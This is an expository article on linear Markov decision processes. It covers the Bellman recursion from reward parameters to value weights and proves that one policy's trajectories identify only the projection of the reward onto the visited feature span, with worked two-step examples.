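# What a policy's own trajectories reveal about the reward in a linear Markov decision process

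## What are a linear Markov decision process, its reward parameters and a policy's occupancy measure?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in stages. At each stage the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves, partly at random, to a new state. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to act well in an MDP when the rewards and transition probabilities are unknown. In a linear MDP, each state and action is described by a list of known numbers, called features, and the expected reward and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. The expected reward at each stage is therefore determined by a single unknown vector of coefficients, called the reward parameter.

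Often the only available data come from following one policy, such as a clinic's fixed treatment rule. Such data can leave part of the reward parameter undetermined, however many records there are. Identifying that part requires a precise model and a precise definition of what it means for data to determine a number.

### States, actions and values

An episode lasts H time steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h the agent is in state s_h, takes action a_h and receives a reward with mean r_h(s_h,a_h). The next state is drawn from the transition distribution P_h(·|s_h,a_h). The process is called Markov because this distribution depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. The subscript h indicates that rewards and transitions can change from step to step. A policy π specifies the probability π_h(a|s) of taking action a in state s at step h. A trajectory is the sequence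 of states, actions and rewards in one episode.

Two functions measure how well a policy π does from a given step onward. The value function V_h^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h to the end of the episode, for an agent that starts step h in state s and follows π. The Q-function Q_h^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and then follows π, so it is defined even for actions that π never takes. The expected return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode.

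### The linear assumption

The usual definition comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. It starts from a feature map φ, known to the learner, which turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers. The MDP is linear if, for every step h, there exist a vector θ_h of d numbers and a list μ_h of d signed measures over states (weightings that may be negative) such that, for all s, a and s′,

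r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h

P_h(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ_h(s′).

The learner knows neither θ_h nor μ_h. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and three bounds fix the scale: ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1 for every state-action pair, ‖θ_h‖ ≤ √d, and ‖μ_h(S)‖ ≤ √d, where μ_h(S) is the vector of total masses of the d measures. Without such a convention, one could double every feature, halve θ_h and μ_h, and have the same process. The map φ can be any nonlinear function of the raw state description.

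The unknown θ_h consists of d numbers, while the unknown μ_h consists of d numbers for every possible next state. With infinitely many states, μ_h can therefore have infinitely many degrees of freedom, and no finite sample can fully determine it. Jin and colleagues still gave an algorithm whose regret (its total shortfall against the best policy) over T time steps grows roughly as √(d³H³T). This bound depends on the number of features, d, but not on the number of states, which is the model's main attraction.

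The transition assumption also restricts the features. Transition probabilities sum to one, so φ(s,a)·μ_h(S) = 1 for every state-action pair, and all feature vectors lie on a single hyperplane. Adding c·μ_h(S) to θ_h therefore raises every reward at step h by c.

In the tabular case, there are finitely many states and actions, d is the number of state-action pairs, and φ(s,a) is "one-hot", meaning it has a 1 in the coordinate for (s,a) and 0 elsewhere. Then θ_h is the table of rewards at step h, and knowing the reward of one pair gives no information about the reward of any other. Every finite MDP is linear in this sense, so the linearity assumption is restrictive only when d is smaller than the number of state-action pairs.

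With simplex features, the d coordinates of φ(s,a) are nonnegative and sum to one, so they act as mixing weights, and each coordinate of μ_h can be a probability distribution over next states. A state-action pair with features (0.3, 0.7) draws its next state from distribution 1 with probability 0.3 and from distribution 2 with probability 0.7. Its mean reward is 0.3 times the first coordinate of θ_h plus 0.7 times the second, so observing that reward, even without noise, gives one equation in two unknowns. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward tampering, uses such probability distributions instead of signed measures in its definition of a linear Markov decision process.

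### Why linear Q-functions are not enough

In a linear MDP, the Q-function of every policy is linear in φ, with coefficients called value weights. This follows almost immediately from the Bellman equation. Much of the theory assumes only that the Q-functions are linear, not that the rewards and transitions are. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs*, illustrate how this weaker assumption differs from a linear MDP with a process in which two actions have the same features but different rewards and lead to different states.

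A two-step version shows how this can happen. In the starting state, action a gives reward 1 and leads to a state where every action gives reward 0. Action b gives reward 0 and leads to a state where every action gives reward 1. Both actions therefore have a total reward of 1 under every policy. The single feature equals 1 in the starting state and in the state after b, and 0 in the state after a. Every Q-function is then 1 times the feature. But at step 1, actions a and b have the same feature and different rewards, so no θ_1 can produce both rewards.

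We make the stronger assumption here because, if we assume only that the Q-functions are linear, there may be no θ_h, and then we couldn't ask which parts of it the data determine.

Weisz and colleagues trace the difference between the two assumptions to states where the choice of action hardly matters. They define the range of a state as the largest gap in Q-value between two of its actions under any policy. If every Q-function is linear and every state has range at least α > 0, then the rewards and transitions are linear too, with parameter norms that grow as α shrinks. In the two-step example, every state has range zero.

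Jin and colleagues also derive linear transitions from a condition on Q-values. Suppose there are finitely many states, each with two actions that have different features. Take any linear function of the features φ as a guess at the next step's Q-values, and add the current reward to the expected next value under some policy. If the result is linear in φ for every guess and every policy, the transitions must be linear. So an analyst who wants to pass linear functions backward through time for arbitrary policies cannot assume much less than linear transitions.

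Two papers get around this obstacle under the weaker assumption. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a computationally efficient online algorithm for deterministic transitions. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) allows random transitions and uses complete trajectories of one unknown policy. The number of trajectories needed to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as 1/ε². This result requires a coverage condition, which says that for some fixed constant C, no policy visits any set of state-action pairs more than C times as often as the unknown policy does. Both results concern finding a good policy, which doesn't require recovering a reward parameter.

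### Where a policy spends its time

Fix a policy π and an initial state distribution ρ. The occupancy measure d_h^π(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h. It starts at d_1^π = ρ and moves forward one step at a time:

d_{h+1}^π(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a d_h^π(s) π_h(a|s) P_h(s′|s,a).

The probability of being in s′ at the next step is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of getting there. Suppose all episodes start in one state, where π goes left with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4. Left always leads to A, and right leads to A or B with equal probability. Then at step 2, A has occupancy 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 and B has occupancy 1/8. The occupancy of a state-action pair is d_h^π(s,a) = d_h^π(s) π_h(a|s).

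The recursion contains no rewards. They enter only when one computes the return, and they enter linearly:

J(π) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h^π(s,a) r_h(s,a).

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same split in the setting of endless episodes with discounted rewards. A policy and the transitions fix an occupancy measure, and the return is the inner product of that measure with the reward. In a linear MDP the expression shrinks further. Substituting r_h = φ·θ_h gives

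J(π) = Σ_h φ̄_h^π·θ_h, where φ̄_h^π = Σ_{s,a} d_h^π(s,a) φ(s,a)

is the average feature vector that π meets at step h. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) calls this vector the feature-visitation and notes that, with one-hot features, it is the occupancy measure itself. The return of π therefore depends on each θ_h through one number only, its inner product with the average feature vector.

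An occupancy measure determines the policy at every state with positive occupancy, where π_h(a|s) = d_h^π(s,a) / d_h^π(s). At a state with zero occupancy the ratio is 0/0, and trajectories of π contain no information about what π would do there.

### What it means for data to determine a parameter

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different probability distributions of the observed data. If two values θ and θ′ produce the same distribution, no method can tell them apart, because an estimator is a function of the data and its output has the same distribution whether the truth is θ or θ′. Let d be the distance between θ and θ′. No estimate can be less than d/2 from both, so under at least one of the two truths, the error is at least d/2 with probability at least one half. This bound holds for any sample size, whereas more data reduces the error caused by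 noise.

A reward function can also be partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate formalise this by putting two reward functions in the same class if they lead to the same data, even in the limit of infinite data. Any quantity that is constant within each class can still be recovered, which is enough for some purposes.

Linear regression gives a simple example of parameters that the data may not determine. Let y = Xβ + e, where each row of X holds the features of one observation, β holds p unknown coefficients, and the noise e has mean zero and a distribution that does not depend on β. If the rank of X is below p, some nonzero vector v satisfies Xv = 0, so β and β + v imply the same distribution of y. Christensen (2024), in *Double Descent*, splits β into its projection onto the row space of X (the span of its rows) and a remainder orthogonal to that space. The distribution of y depends only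 on the projection.

Statisticians call a combination c·β estimable if some linear function of the data has expectation c·β for every β. This holds exactly when c lies in the row space of X. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) cites a 1973 textbook by C. R. Rao for this classical result. If c = Xᵀa for some vector a, then a·y has expectation a·Xβ = c·β. If c is outside the row space, let v be the component of c orthogonal to it. Then Xv = 0 and c·v = ‖v‖² > 0, so moving β along v changes c·β without changing the distribution of the data.

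Behnam applies the result to software agents that retrieve stored memories before attempting a task. In an example with four memories, each makes an unknown additive contribution to the chance of success, on top of an unknown baseline. Six episodes retrieve each possible pair once. These six observations cannot determine the five unknowns because every episode retrieves exactly two memories, so adding 0.1 to each contribution and subtracting 0.2 from the baseline changes no prediction. The differences between contributions can be estimated, but the individual contributions cannot. Repeating the same six episodes would not help, however often it was done, but adding one episode with a single memory and one with three would make all five unknowns estimable.

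Software doesn't warn of this by default. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, returns a number for every coefficient whether or not the data determine it. Christensen points out that a Bayesian analysis has the same problem, because given the projection of β, the orthogonal remainder has the same distribution before and after seeing the data. Any conclusion about the remainder therefore comes from the prior.

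The mean reward in a linear MDP is also linear in the features, and at step h it equals φ(s,a)·θ_h. Unless otherwise stated, the learner knows φ and sees the states, actions and rewards at every step along independent trajectories of one fixed policy π. Rewards may be noisy, provided the noise depends on θ_h only through the mean. No link between π and the reward is assumed, so π may perform well or badly, and its choices alone are no evidence about θ_h. At each step h, the learner's problem is a regression of observed rewards on features, with θ_h as the coefficients. The rows of the design matrix are the feature vectors that π reaches, and with enough trajectories they span a subspace called the visited span.

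## How does the Bellman equation tie reward parameters to value weights?

A regression of observed rewards on features treats each time step as a separate problem. Many reinforcement-learning methods learn Q-functions without fitting rewards directly. In a linear MDP, this means learning the value weights w_h in Q_h^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w_h. For a fixed policy and known transitions, we can recover the reward parameters from these weights with one matrix multiplication and one subtraction per step.

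### Why every Q-function is linear in the features

The Bellman equation splits a Q-value into the reward at the current step and the expected value of the next state:

Q_h^π(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}^π(s′), with V_{H+1}^π = 0.

This holds in every MDP. In a linear MDP, substituting the linear forms of the reward and the transition probabilities gives

Q_h^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h + Σ_{s′} [φ(s,a)·μ_h(s′)] V_{h+1}^π(s′) = φ(s,a)·[θ_h + Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′) V_{h+1}^π(s′)].

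The last bracket does not depend on s or a, so it is a fixed vector of d numbers. Jin and colleagues define w_h as this vector in their proof that every policy has linear Q-functions. With infinitely many states, the sum becomes an integral.

This argument does not require V_{h+1} to be linear, because linear transitions make the expected value of any function of the next state linear in the current features. The Q-function of any policy, however irregular, therefore has only d coefficients at each step. Jin and colleagues also show that the coefficient vector w_h satisfies ‖w_h‖ ≤ 2H√d for every policy.

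### The recursion

The formula for w_h still contains the value function V_{h+1}. For a deterministic policy, V_{h+1}(s′) is the Q-value of the action that π picks in s′, which is φ(s′,π(s′))·w_{h+1}. Putting this into the bracket gives a recursion that runs backward from the last step:

w_H = θ_H

w_h = θ_h + M_h w_{h+1}, where M_h = Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′) φ(s′,π(s′))ᵀ.

The continuation matrix M_h is d × d because each of its terms is a column of d numbers times a row of d numbers. If π randomises, the average feature vector Σ_a π_{h+1}(a|s′) φ(s′,a) replaces φ(s′,π(s′)).

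To see what M_h does, multiply its transpose by a feature vector:

M_hᵀ φ(s,a) = Σ_{s′} P_h(s′|s,a) φ(s′,π(s′)).

The right-hand side is the expected feature vector at the next step if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The matrix therefore combines the transitions with the policy's choice of action. It has d² entries even when μ_h has infinitely many degrees of freedom, and the recursion depends on the transitions only through this matrix.

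Applying the recursion repeatedly gives

w_h = θ_h + M_h θ_{h+1} + M_h M_{h+1} θ_{h+2} + ⋯ + M_h M_{h+1}⋯M_{H−1} θ_H.

The reward parameter θ_k of a later step k is multiplied by k − h matrices, one for each transition in between, before it contributes to w_h. In a ten-step episode, θ_10 is multiplied by nine matrices before it contributes to w_1. If the product of these matrices maps some direction of θ_10 to zero, changing θ_10 in that direction changes w_10 but not w_1.

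The same matrices carry average features forward in time. If φ̄_h is the average feature vector under π at step h, then φ̄_{h+1} = M_hᵀ φ̄_h. This gives two ways to compute the return J(π): carry rewards back to the first step and take φ̄_1·w_1, or carry features forward and sum φ̄_h·θ_h over all steps.

For a single policy, the recursion holds if rewards are linear in φ and the expected next feature vector under that policy is a linear function of the current one. This is weaker than assuming linear transitions, which guarantee the second condition for all policies at once. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), which estimates the value of one policy from data collected under another, makes an assumption of this weaker kind. It assumes that the operator taking a function of state-action pairs to its expected value one step later, under the policy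 being evaluated, maps the chosen class of functions into itself.

### A two-step example

The following process has H = 2 and three features. Every episode starts in state x and moves to u or v for the second and last step. Each state has two actions, one of which the policy π always takes. The unknowns are

θ_1 = (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), θ_2 = (0.2, 0.8, 0.6), μ_1(u) = (1, 0, ½), μ_1(v) = (0, 1, ½).

| Step | State | Action | Features | Mean reward |
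|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | policy's | (½, ½, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | x | other | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 |
| 2 | u | policy's | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 |
| 2 | u | other | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 |
| 2 | v | policy's | (½, ½, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | v | other | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 |

The rewards follow from the features, so the policy's action at x earns ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5. Both actions at x lead to u and v with probability ½ each, since (½, ½, 0)·(1, 0, ½) and (0, 0, 1)·(1, 0, ½) both equal ½. The features are simplex features, and the three coordinates of μ_1 correspond to different distributions over next states: always u, always v, and an even mixture.

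The continuation matrix is the sum of μ_1(u) times the row (1, 0, 0) and μ_1(v) times the row (½, ½, 0). Its rows are

(1, 0, 0)

(½, ½, 0)

(¾, ¼, 0).

Each row is the policy's average feature vector at step 2 when the next state comes from the corresponding distribution. For example, the third row is (¾, ¼, 0), the average of (1, 0, 0) and (½, ½, 0).

There is no step after the second, so w_2 = θ_2 = (0.2, 0.8, 0.6). Multiplying by the matrix gives M_1 w_2 = (0.2, 0.5, 0.35), and hence

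w_1 = (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) + (0.2, 0.5, 0.35) = (0.6, 1.1, 0.45).

The Q-value of the policy's action at x is then ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1.1 = 0.85. Adding up the rewards gives the same number, since the policy earns 0.5 at step 1 and then 0.2 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. The other action at x has a Q-value of 0.45, the third coordinate of w_1, because it earns 0.1 before the same second step.

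The third column of M_1 is zero because the policy's features at u and v both have a zero third entry. So replacing the 0.6 in θ_2 with any other number would leave w_1 unchanged.

### Recovering the rewards

Rearranging the recursion gives the reward parameters in terms of the value weights:

θ_H = w_H, and θ_h = w_h − M_h w_{h+1} for every earlier step.

In the example, θ_1 = (0.6, 1.1, 0.45) − (0.2, 0.5, 0.35) = (0.4, 0.6, 0.1). The formula multiplies by the continuation matrix M_h and never inverts it, so it works even when M_h is singular. If the H reward parameters are stacked into one long vector and the H value weights into another, the matrix that maps the first to the second has identity blocks on its diagonal and zeros below them, so its determinant is 1 whatever the policy and the transitions. The value weights and continuation matrices together therefore determine all the reward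 parameters. When the reward parameters are computed this way, an error in w_5 affects only θ_4 and θ_5.

The value weights at a single step are not enough to recover the reward parameters. If every reward in the example rises by 0.1 at step 1 and falls by 0.1 at step 2, the parameters become θ_1 = (0.5, 0.7, 0.2) and θ_2 = (0.1, 0.7, 0.5). The total reward from every starting point stays the same and w_1 is still (0.6, 1.1, 0.45), so the change appears only in w_2.

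A Q-function determines its weights uniquely only if the features of all state-action pairs span all d dimensions. Otherwise, one can add to w_h a vector z orthogonal to every feature vector without changing any Q-value. The formula then returns θ_h + z, which gives the same rewards as θ_h. The previous step's reward parameter does not change, because M_{h−1} z = 0.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use the inverse formula to decide whether a given set of value weights could have come from an admissible reward. In terms of the weights, the limit ‖θ_h‖ ≤ √d becomes ‖w_h − M_h w_{h+1}‖ ≤ √d. They show that this limit holds whenever every ‖w_h‖ is at most 1/(2S), where S is the number of states. This condition is much stricter than necessary. In the example, ‖w_1‖ is about 1.33, far above the 1/(2S) threshold of about 0.17, yet both reward parameters easily satisfy the norm limit.

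Trajectories from a single policy don't give the complete weight vectors. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that in this case the one-to-one correspondence holds only for the projections of θ_h and w_h onto the span of the visited features.

### Why the policy has to stay fixed

The Q-function is linear in φ for every policy, including an optimal one. The value weights are also linear in the reward parameters, but only if the policy stays fixed while the rewards vary. M_h then depends only on the transitions and policy features, so the weights for the sum of two rewards are the sum of the weights for each.

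An optimal policy changes with the reward. Its Q-function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which replaces the value of the policy's action in the next state by the maximum over all actions:

w_h* = θ_h + Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′) max_a [φ(s′,a)·w_{h+1}*].

In state u of the example, the policy's action has value 1 and the other action has value 0 when θ_2 = (1, 0, 0). These values are swapped when θ_2 = (0, 0, 1). The best achievable value is 1 in both cases, and it is still 1, not 2, when θ_2 is the sum (1, 0, 1). The fixed policy's value is 1 in the first case, 0 in the second and 1 for the sum, so its values add when the parameters do.

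With the example's original rewards, an optimal agent would take the action the policy doesn't take in both u and v, earning 0.6 in u and 0.8 in v. This gives w_1* = (1.0, 1.4, 0.8) and raises the Q-value of the policy's action at x from 0.85 to 1.2. Raising the third coordinate of θ_2 by 0.1 would raise w_1* by (0.1, 0, 0.05). If that coordinate were 0 instead of 0.6, the same increase would have no effect, because the agent would still prefer the policy's action at u. The effect of changing a reward depends on its current value, so no single matrix can describe it.

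Even with the maximum in the Bellman equation, one can recover θ_h from w_h*, w_{h+1}* and the transitions by computing the maxima and subtracting them. But the map from rewards to optimal weights is not linear, because its slope changes wherever the best action changes. Null spaces, projections and ranks therefore cannot describe the whole map.

### Endless episodes

Much of the older literature has no final step. Instead, rewards and transitions are the same at every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The subscripts then disappear, and the recursion becomes an equation with w on both sides:

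w = θ + γMw, or θ = (I − γM)w.

For instance, if every reward equals a constant c, then θ = c·μ(S) up to a vector that affects no reward, where μ(S) is the vector of total masses of the measures. Since M leaves μ(S) unchanged, w = c·μ(S)/(1 − γ), and every Q-value is c/(1 − γ), as it should be.

Computing θ from w takes one multiplication, but computing w from θ requires solving a linear system, which can be slow when γ is close to 1. *Accelerated and instance-optimal policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (Li, Lan and Pananjady, 2021) gives a lower bound for methods that build each new guess from the starting guess and the temporal differences of earlier ones. A temporal difference is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation at the current guess. On a worst-case process, any such method needs on the order of log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps to come within ε of the true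 values.

The equation w = θ + γMw is a special case of one that researchers had long used to approximate values. Linear fixed-point methods, such as the temporal-difference learning that Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, are used to find weights that satisfy the Bellman equation as nearly as the features allow. Another approach is to fit one linear model that predicts rewards from features and another that predicts the next features from the current ones, then solve the fitted model exactly. In *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (2008), Parr, Li and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same weights, w = (I − γP_Φ)⁻¹ r_Φ, where r_Φ holds the fitted reward coefficients and P_Φ is the fitted matrix for the next features. In a linear MDP whose features span all d dimensions, r_Φ is θ and P_Φ is M, and both fits are exact.

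Parr and colleagues also showed that the Bellman error (the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation) equals the error in the reward fit plus γ times the error in the feature fit, weighted by w. Both terms are zero in a linear MDP. A zero Bellman error does not imply that both terms are zero, because two nonzero errors can cancel. Their example is a single feature that equals the true value function. The errors also cancel in the earlier two-step process, where two actions have the same feature but different rewards. A linear model of the rewards is off by ½ in opposite directions for the two actions, and for each action, a linear model of the next feature is off by ½ the other way.

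For general features, the inverse of I − γP_Φ may not give meaningful values. Parr and colleagues note that the fitted matrix can have a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) above 1/γ, in which case the fitted model assigns infinite value to some states. This cannot happen when the expected next features are an exact linear function of the current features, as they are in a linear MDP. If Mz = λz, then the expected next value of the function φ(s,a)·z is λ times its current value. The absolute value of an average can't exceed the largest absolute value among the numbers averaged, so |λ| ≤ 1 as long as the function is not zero everywhere.

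### Successor features

The discounted equation also separates what the agent wants from how the world behaves. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this separation. They define the successor features ψ^π(s,a) as the expected discounted sum of all feature vectors that the agent meets after taking action a in state s and then following π. If rewards are linear in the features, then

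Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·θ.

Barreto and colleagues write the reward weights as w instead of θ. Successor features generalise Peter Dayan's successor representation (1993), which predicts future visits to states instead of future features. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the idea from Dayan through Barreto and colleagues to later versions that use deep networks.

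Successor features ψ satisfy their own Bellman equation, with features in place of rewards, so any method for learning values can also learn them. They do not require linear transitions, but in general ψ can be a complicated function of the state and action that the agent has to learn separately. In a linear MDP, ψ is a fixed linear transformation of the current features, ψ^π(s,a) = (I − γMᵀ)⁻¹ φ(s,a).

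When the reward changes but the transitions do not, the old ψ and the new θ give the old policy's new value without new trajectories. Barreto and colleagues mention a producer whose production line is stable but whose prices vary. In that case, new prices mean a new θ. In the two-step example, the policy's average features starting from x are (½, ½, 0) at step 1 and (¾, ¼, 0) at step 2. If θ_2 changed to (0.6, 0.4, 0.6), the expected second reward would be ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55, and the policy's value would rise from 0.85 to 1.05.

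Barreto and colleagues evaluate each of several stored policies on the new reward before taking a maximum. Each evaluation is linear in θ, and only the maximum is nonlinear. In every state, their agent picks the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy. They prove that this agent does at least as well as every stored policy, up to a loss of 2ε/(1 − γ) when the Q-values are accurate to within ε.

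### Solving for the transitions instead

The Bellman equation links rewards, values and transitions, and one can solve it for any of the three. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, assume that the Q-values, the policy and the rewards are known and solve for the transitions. This is harder than solving for the reward, because each state-action pair gives only one equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of every possible next state rather than a single reward.

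In the two-step example, the next state contributes 0.35 to the Q-value of the policy's action at x. If u and v are the only possible next states, with values 0.2 and 0.5, then each must have probability ½. But if there were a third state with value 0.35, moving there with certainty would give the same Q-value, as would many mixtures of the three.

Letcher and colleagues obtain more equations by considering agents that have learned Q-values for several reward functions, or goals. In a finite process with random transitions, having as many goals as states is enough to determine the transitions for almost every choice of rewards. With deterministic transitions, one goal is usually enough, because the reward and value then only have to distinguish the next state from the others. Their algorithm, P-learning, adjusts a model of the transitions until the Bellman equation holds as closely as possible.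 When the equations don't fully determine the transitions, the version for finite processes keeps the undetermined part of its initial guess.

P-learning was tested on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, using an agent with four goals for the position of its fingertip. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model of the arm's motion had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal on three new goals, including one that specified an angular velocity, although no training goal had involved velocity. In practice, a few goals that involve only part of the state can therefore be enough, even though the theorems for continuous states require many more.

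Adding goals helps identify the transitions in a way that adding policies doesn't. For any number of states from four upward, Letcher and colleagues construct processes whose transitions can't be determined even from the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor, if those Q-values all come from a single reward function.

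## Which part of the reward parameters do a policy's own trajectories determine?

The formula θ_h = w_h − M_h w_{h+1} recovers the reward parameters from complete weight vectors, but trajectories of one policy π do not supply complete vectors because they contain no rewards from state-action pairs that π never visits. The features of the pairs that π visits at step h span a subspace U_h, called the visited span. Every parameter vector is the sum of its orthogonal projection onto U_h, called the visible component, and a remainder orthogonal to every visited feature vector, called the hidden component. The trajectories determine only the visible component of each θ_h.

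In symbols, let Π_h be the matrix that projects vectors onto U_h. Then

θ_h = θ_h^∥ + θ_h^⊥, where θ_h^∥ = Π_h θ_h,

and the value weights w_h split in the same way. To begin with, π is deterministic.

### The correspondence and its proof

The central result is Lemma B.6 of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues. For a fixed policy and known transitions, it makes two claims:

1. The visible components of θ_1, …, θ_H determine the visible components of w_1, …, w_H, and vice versa.
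2. Changing the hidden component of any θ_h leaves the mean reward at every visited pair unchanged.

For the second claim, suppose v is orthogonal to U_h. Then φ(s,a)·(θ_h + v) = φ(s,a)·θ_h at every pair that π visits at step h. The transitions do not depend on θ_h, and the reward noise depends on it only through the mean, so θ_h and θ_h + v give the same distribution of trajectories. No estimator can therefore distinguish θ_h from θ_h + v, even with infinitely many episodes.

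The visible component, on the other hand, is identifiable. The distribution of the data fixes the mean reward at each visited pair, and these means are the inner products of θ_h with a set of vectors that spans U_h. If two vectors in U_h have the same inner products with all of that set, their difference lies in U_h and is also orthogonal to U_h, so it is zero. There is an explicit formula. Let φ_h be the feature vector and r_h the reward that π meets at step h of a random episode, and let Σ_h = E[φ_h φ_hᵀ] be the feature covariance. Then

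θ_h^∥ = Σ_h⁺ E[φ_h r_h].

The pseudo-inverse Σ_h⁺ inverts Σ_h on the range of Σ_h and maps to zero every vector orthogonal to that range. The range is U_h, because vᵀΣ_h v = E[(φ_h·v)²] is zero exactly when v is orthogonal to the visited features.

The first claim follows by working backward through the Bellman equation. At the last step, Q-values and mean rewards coincide, so w_H^∥ = θ_H^∥. At an earlier step, projecting both sides of the recursion onto U_h gives

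w_h^∥ = θ_h^∥ + Σ_{s′} Π_h μ_h(s′) Q_{h+1}^π(s′,π(s′)).

The published proof stops here and treats the next step's Q-values as given. But the sum runs over all next states, including those that π never reaches, and the Q-values there can depend on the hidden component of w_{h+1}. Showing that visible weights depend only on visible quantities therefore requires checking both the next states that π reaches and those it doesn't.

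Suppose first that π never reaches s′ at step h+1. Its occupancy is then

0 = d_{h+1}^π(s′) = Σ_{s,a} d_h^π(s,a) [φ(s,a)·μ_h(s′)].

Each bracket is a transition probability, so no term is negative, and the terms can sum to zero only if each is zero. So φ(s,a)·μ_h(s′) = 0 at every visited pair, which means that μ_h(s′) is orthogonal to U_h and Π_h μ_h(s′) = 0. The state therefore drops out of the sum, whatever its Q-value. This holds even though the coordinates of μ_h may be negative, because φ(s,a)·μ_h(B) can't be negative for any set of states B, as Jin and colleagues point out.

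Now suppose π reaches s′. Then φ(s′,π(s′)) is one of the vectors that span U_{h+1}, so its inner products with w_{h+1} and w_{h+1}^∥ are equal.

Together, the two cases turn the projected recursion into

w_h^∥ = θ_h^∥ + Π_h M_h w_{h+1}^∥,

which contains only visible components. Solving it for w_h^∥ gives the values from the rewards, and solving it for θ_h^∥ gives the rewards from the values. This completes the proof. With infinitely many states, the same argument works if U_h is the range of Σ_h and sets of probability zero replace unreached states.

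A small change to the earlier two-step example illustrates the first case. Let the untried action at x lead to a new state z, where the policy's action has features (0, 0, 1), and let the three coordinates of μ_1 correspond to moving to u, v and z. The third row of M_1 becomes (0, 0, 1), and w_1 becomes (0.6, 1.1, 0.7). The hidden third coordinate of θ_2, which is 0.6, now contributes to w_1, but only to its third coordinate. That coordinate is also hidden, because the policy's features at x are (½, ½, 0).

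Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state the lemma under the strict condition from the previous section, ‖w_h‖ ≤ 1/(2S), which keeps ‖θ_h‖ within √d. The proof does not use this condition, but it matters when they ask whether an attacker can construct an admissible false reward.

### Learning the continuation matrix from the same trajectories

The lemma assumes known transitions, but the recursion uses them only through the projected matrix Π_h M_h, and a learner can compute this matrix from the trajectories. Given the current state and action, the expected next feature vector is M_hᵀφ_h. Multiplying φ_h by the transpose of the next feature vector and averaging over episodes gives E[φ_h φ_{h+1}ᵀ] = Σ_h M_h, and so

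Σ_h⁺ E[φ_h φ_{h+1}ᵀ] = Π_h M_h.

The trajectories of π therefore determine the whole visible recursion. The value weights can also be computed directly, without a continuation matrix, as w_h^∥ = Σ_h⁺ E[φ_h G_h], where G_h = r_h + ⋯ + r_H is the total reward from step h onward.

*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* uses a sample version of the matrix formula and adds a small multiple of the identity to the covariance so that an ordinary inverse exists. The paper proves that running the recursion with this estimated matrix gives the same estimate of a policy's value as fitted Q-iteration, which doesn't estimate transitions. Fitted Q-iteration works backward from the last step and, at each step, regresses the reward plus the estimated next value on the features.

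The data also determine only part of the transition parameters. They determine φ(s,a)·μ_h(s′) at visited pairs, and hence the projection Π_h μ_h(s′) for each next state s′. If an untried action's features lie outside the visited span, the data don't determine where it leads, just as they don't determine its reward.

### The two-step example

In the original example, every episode starts in x and moves to u or v with equal probability. The policy's features are (½, ½, 0) at x, (1, 0, 0) at u and (½, ½, 0) at v. So U_1 is one-dimensional and consists of all multiples of (1, 1, 0), while U_2 is two-dimensional and consists of all vectors whose third coordinate is zero. The visible components are

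θ_1^∥ = (0.5, 0.5, 0), θ_2^∥ = (0.2, 0.8, 0).

The first is the projection of (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), and the second is (0.2, 0.8, 0.6) without its third coordinate.

The learner can reach the value weights from data alone. The covariance Σ_1 has ¼ in each of its four top-left entries and zeros elsewhere, and its pseudo-inverse has 1 in the same four places. The average of φ_1 φ_2ᵀ has rows (⅜, ⅛, 0), (⅜, ⅛, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Their product has rows

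(¾, ¼, 0)

(¾, ¼, 0)

(0, 0, 0),

which is Π_1 M_1. Applying it to w_2^∥ = (0.2, 0.8, 0) gives (0.35, 0.35, 0), so w_1^∥ = (0.85, 0.85, 0). The policy's action at x is worth ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.85, as before.

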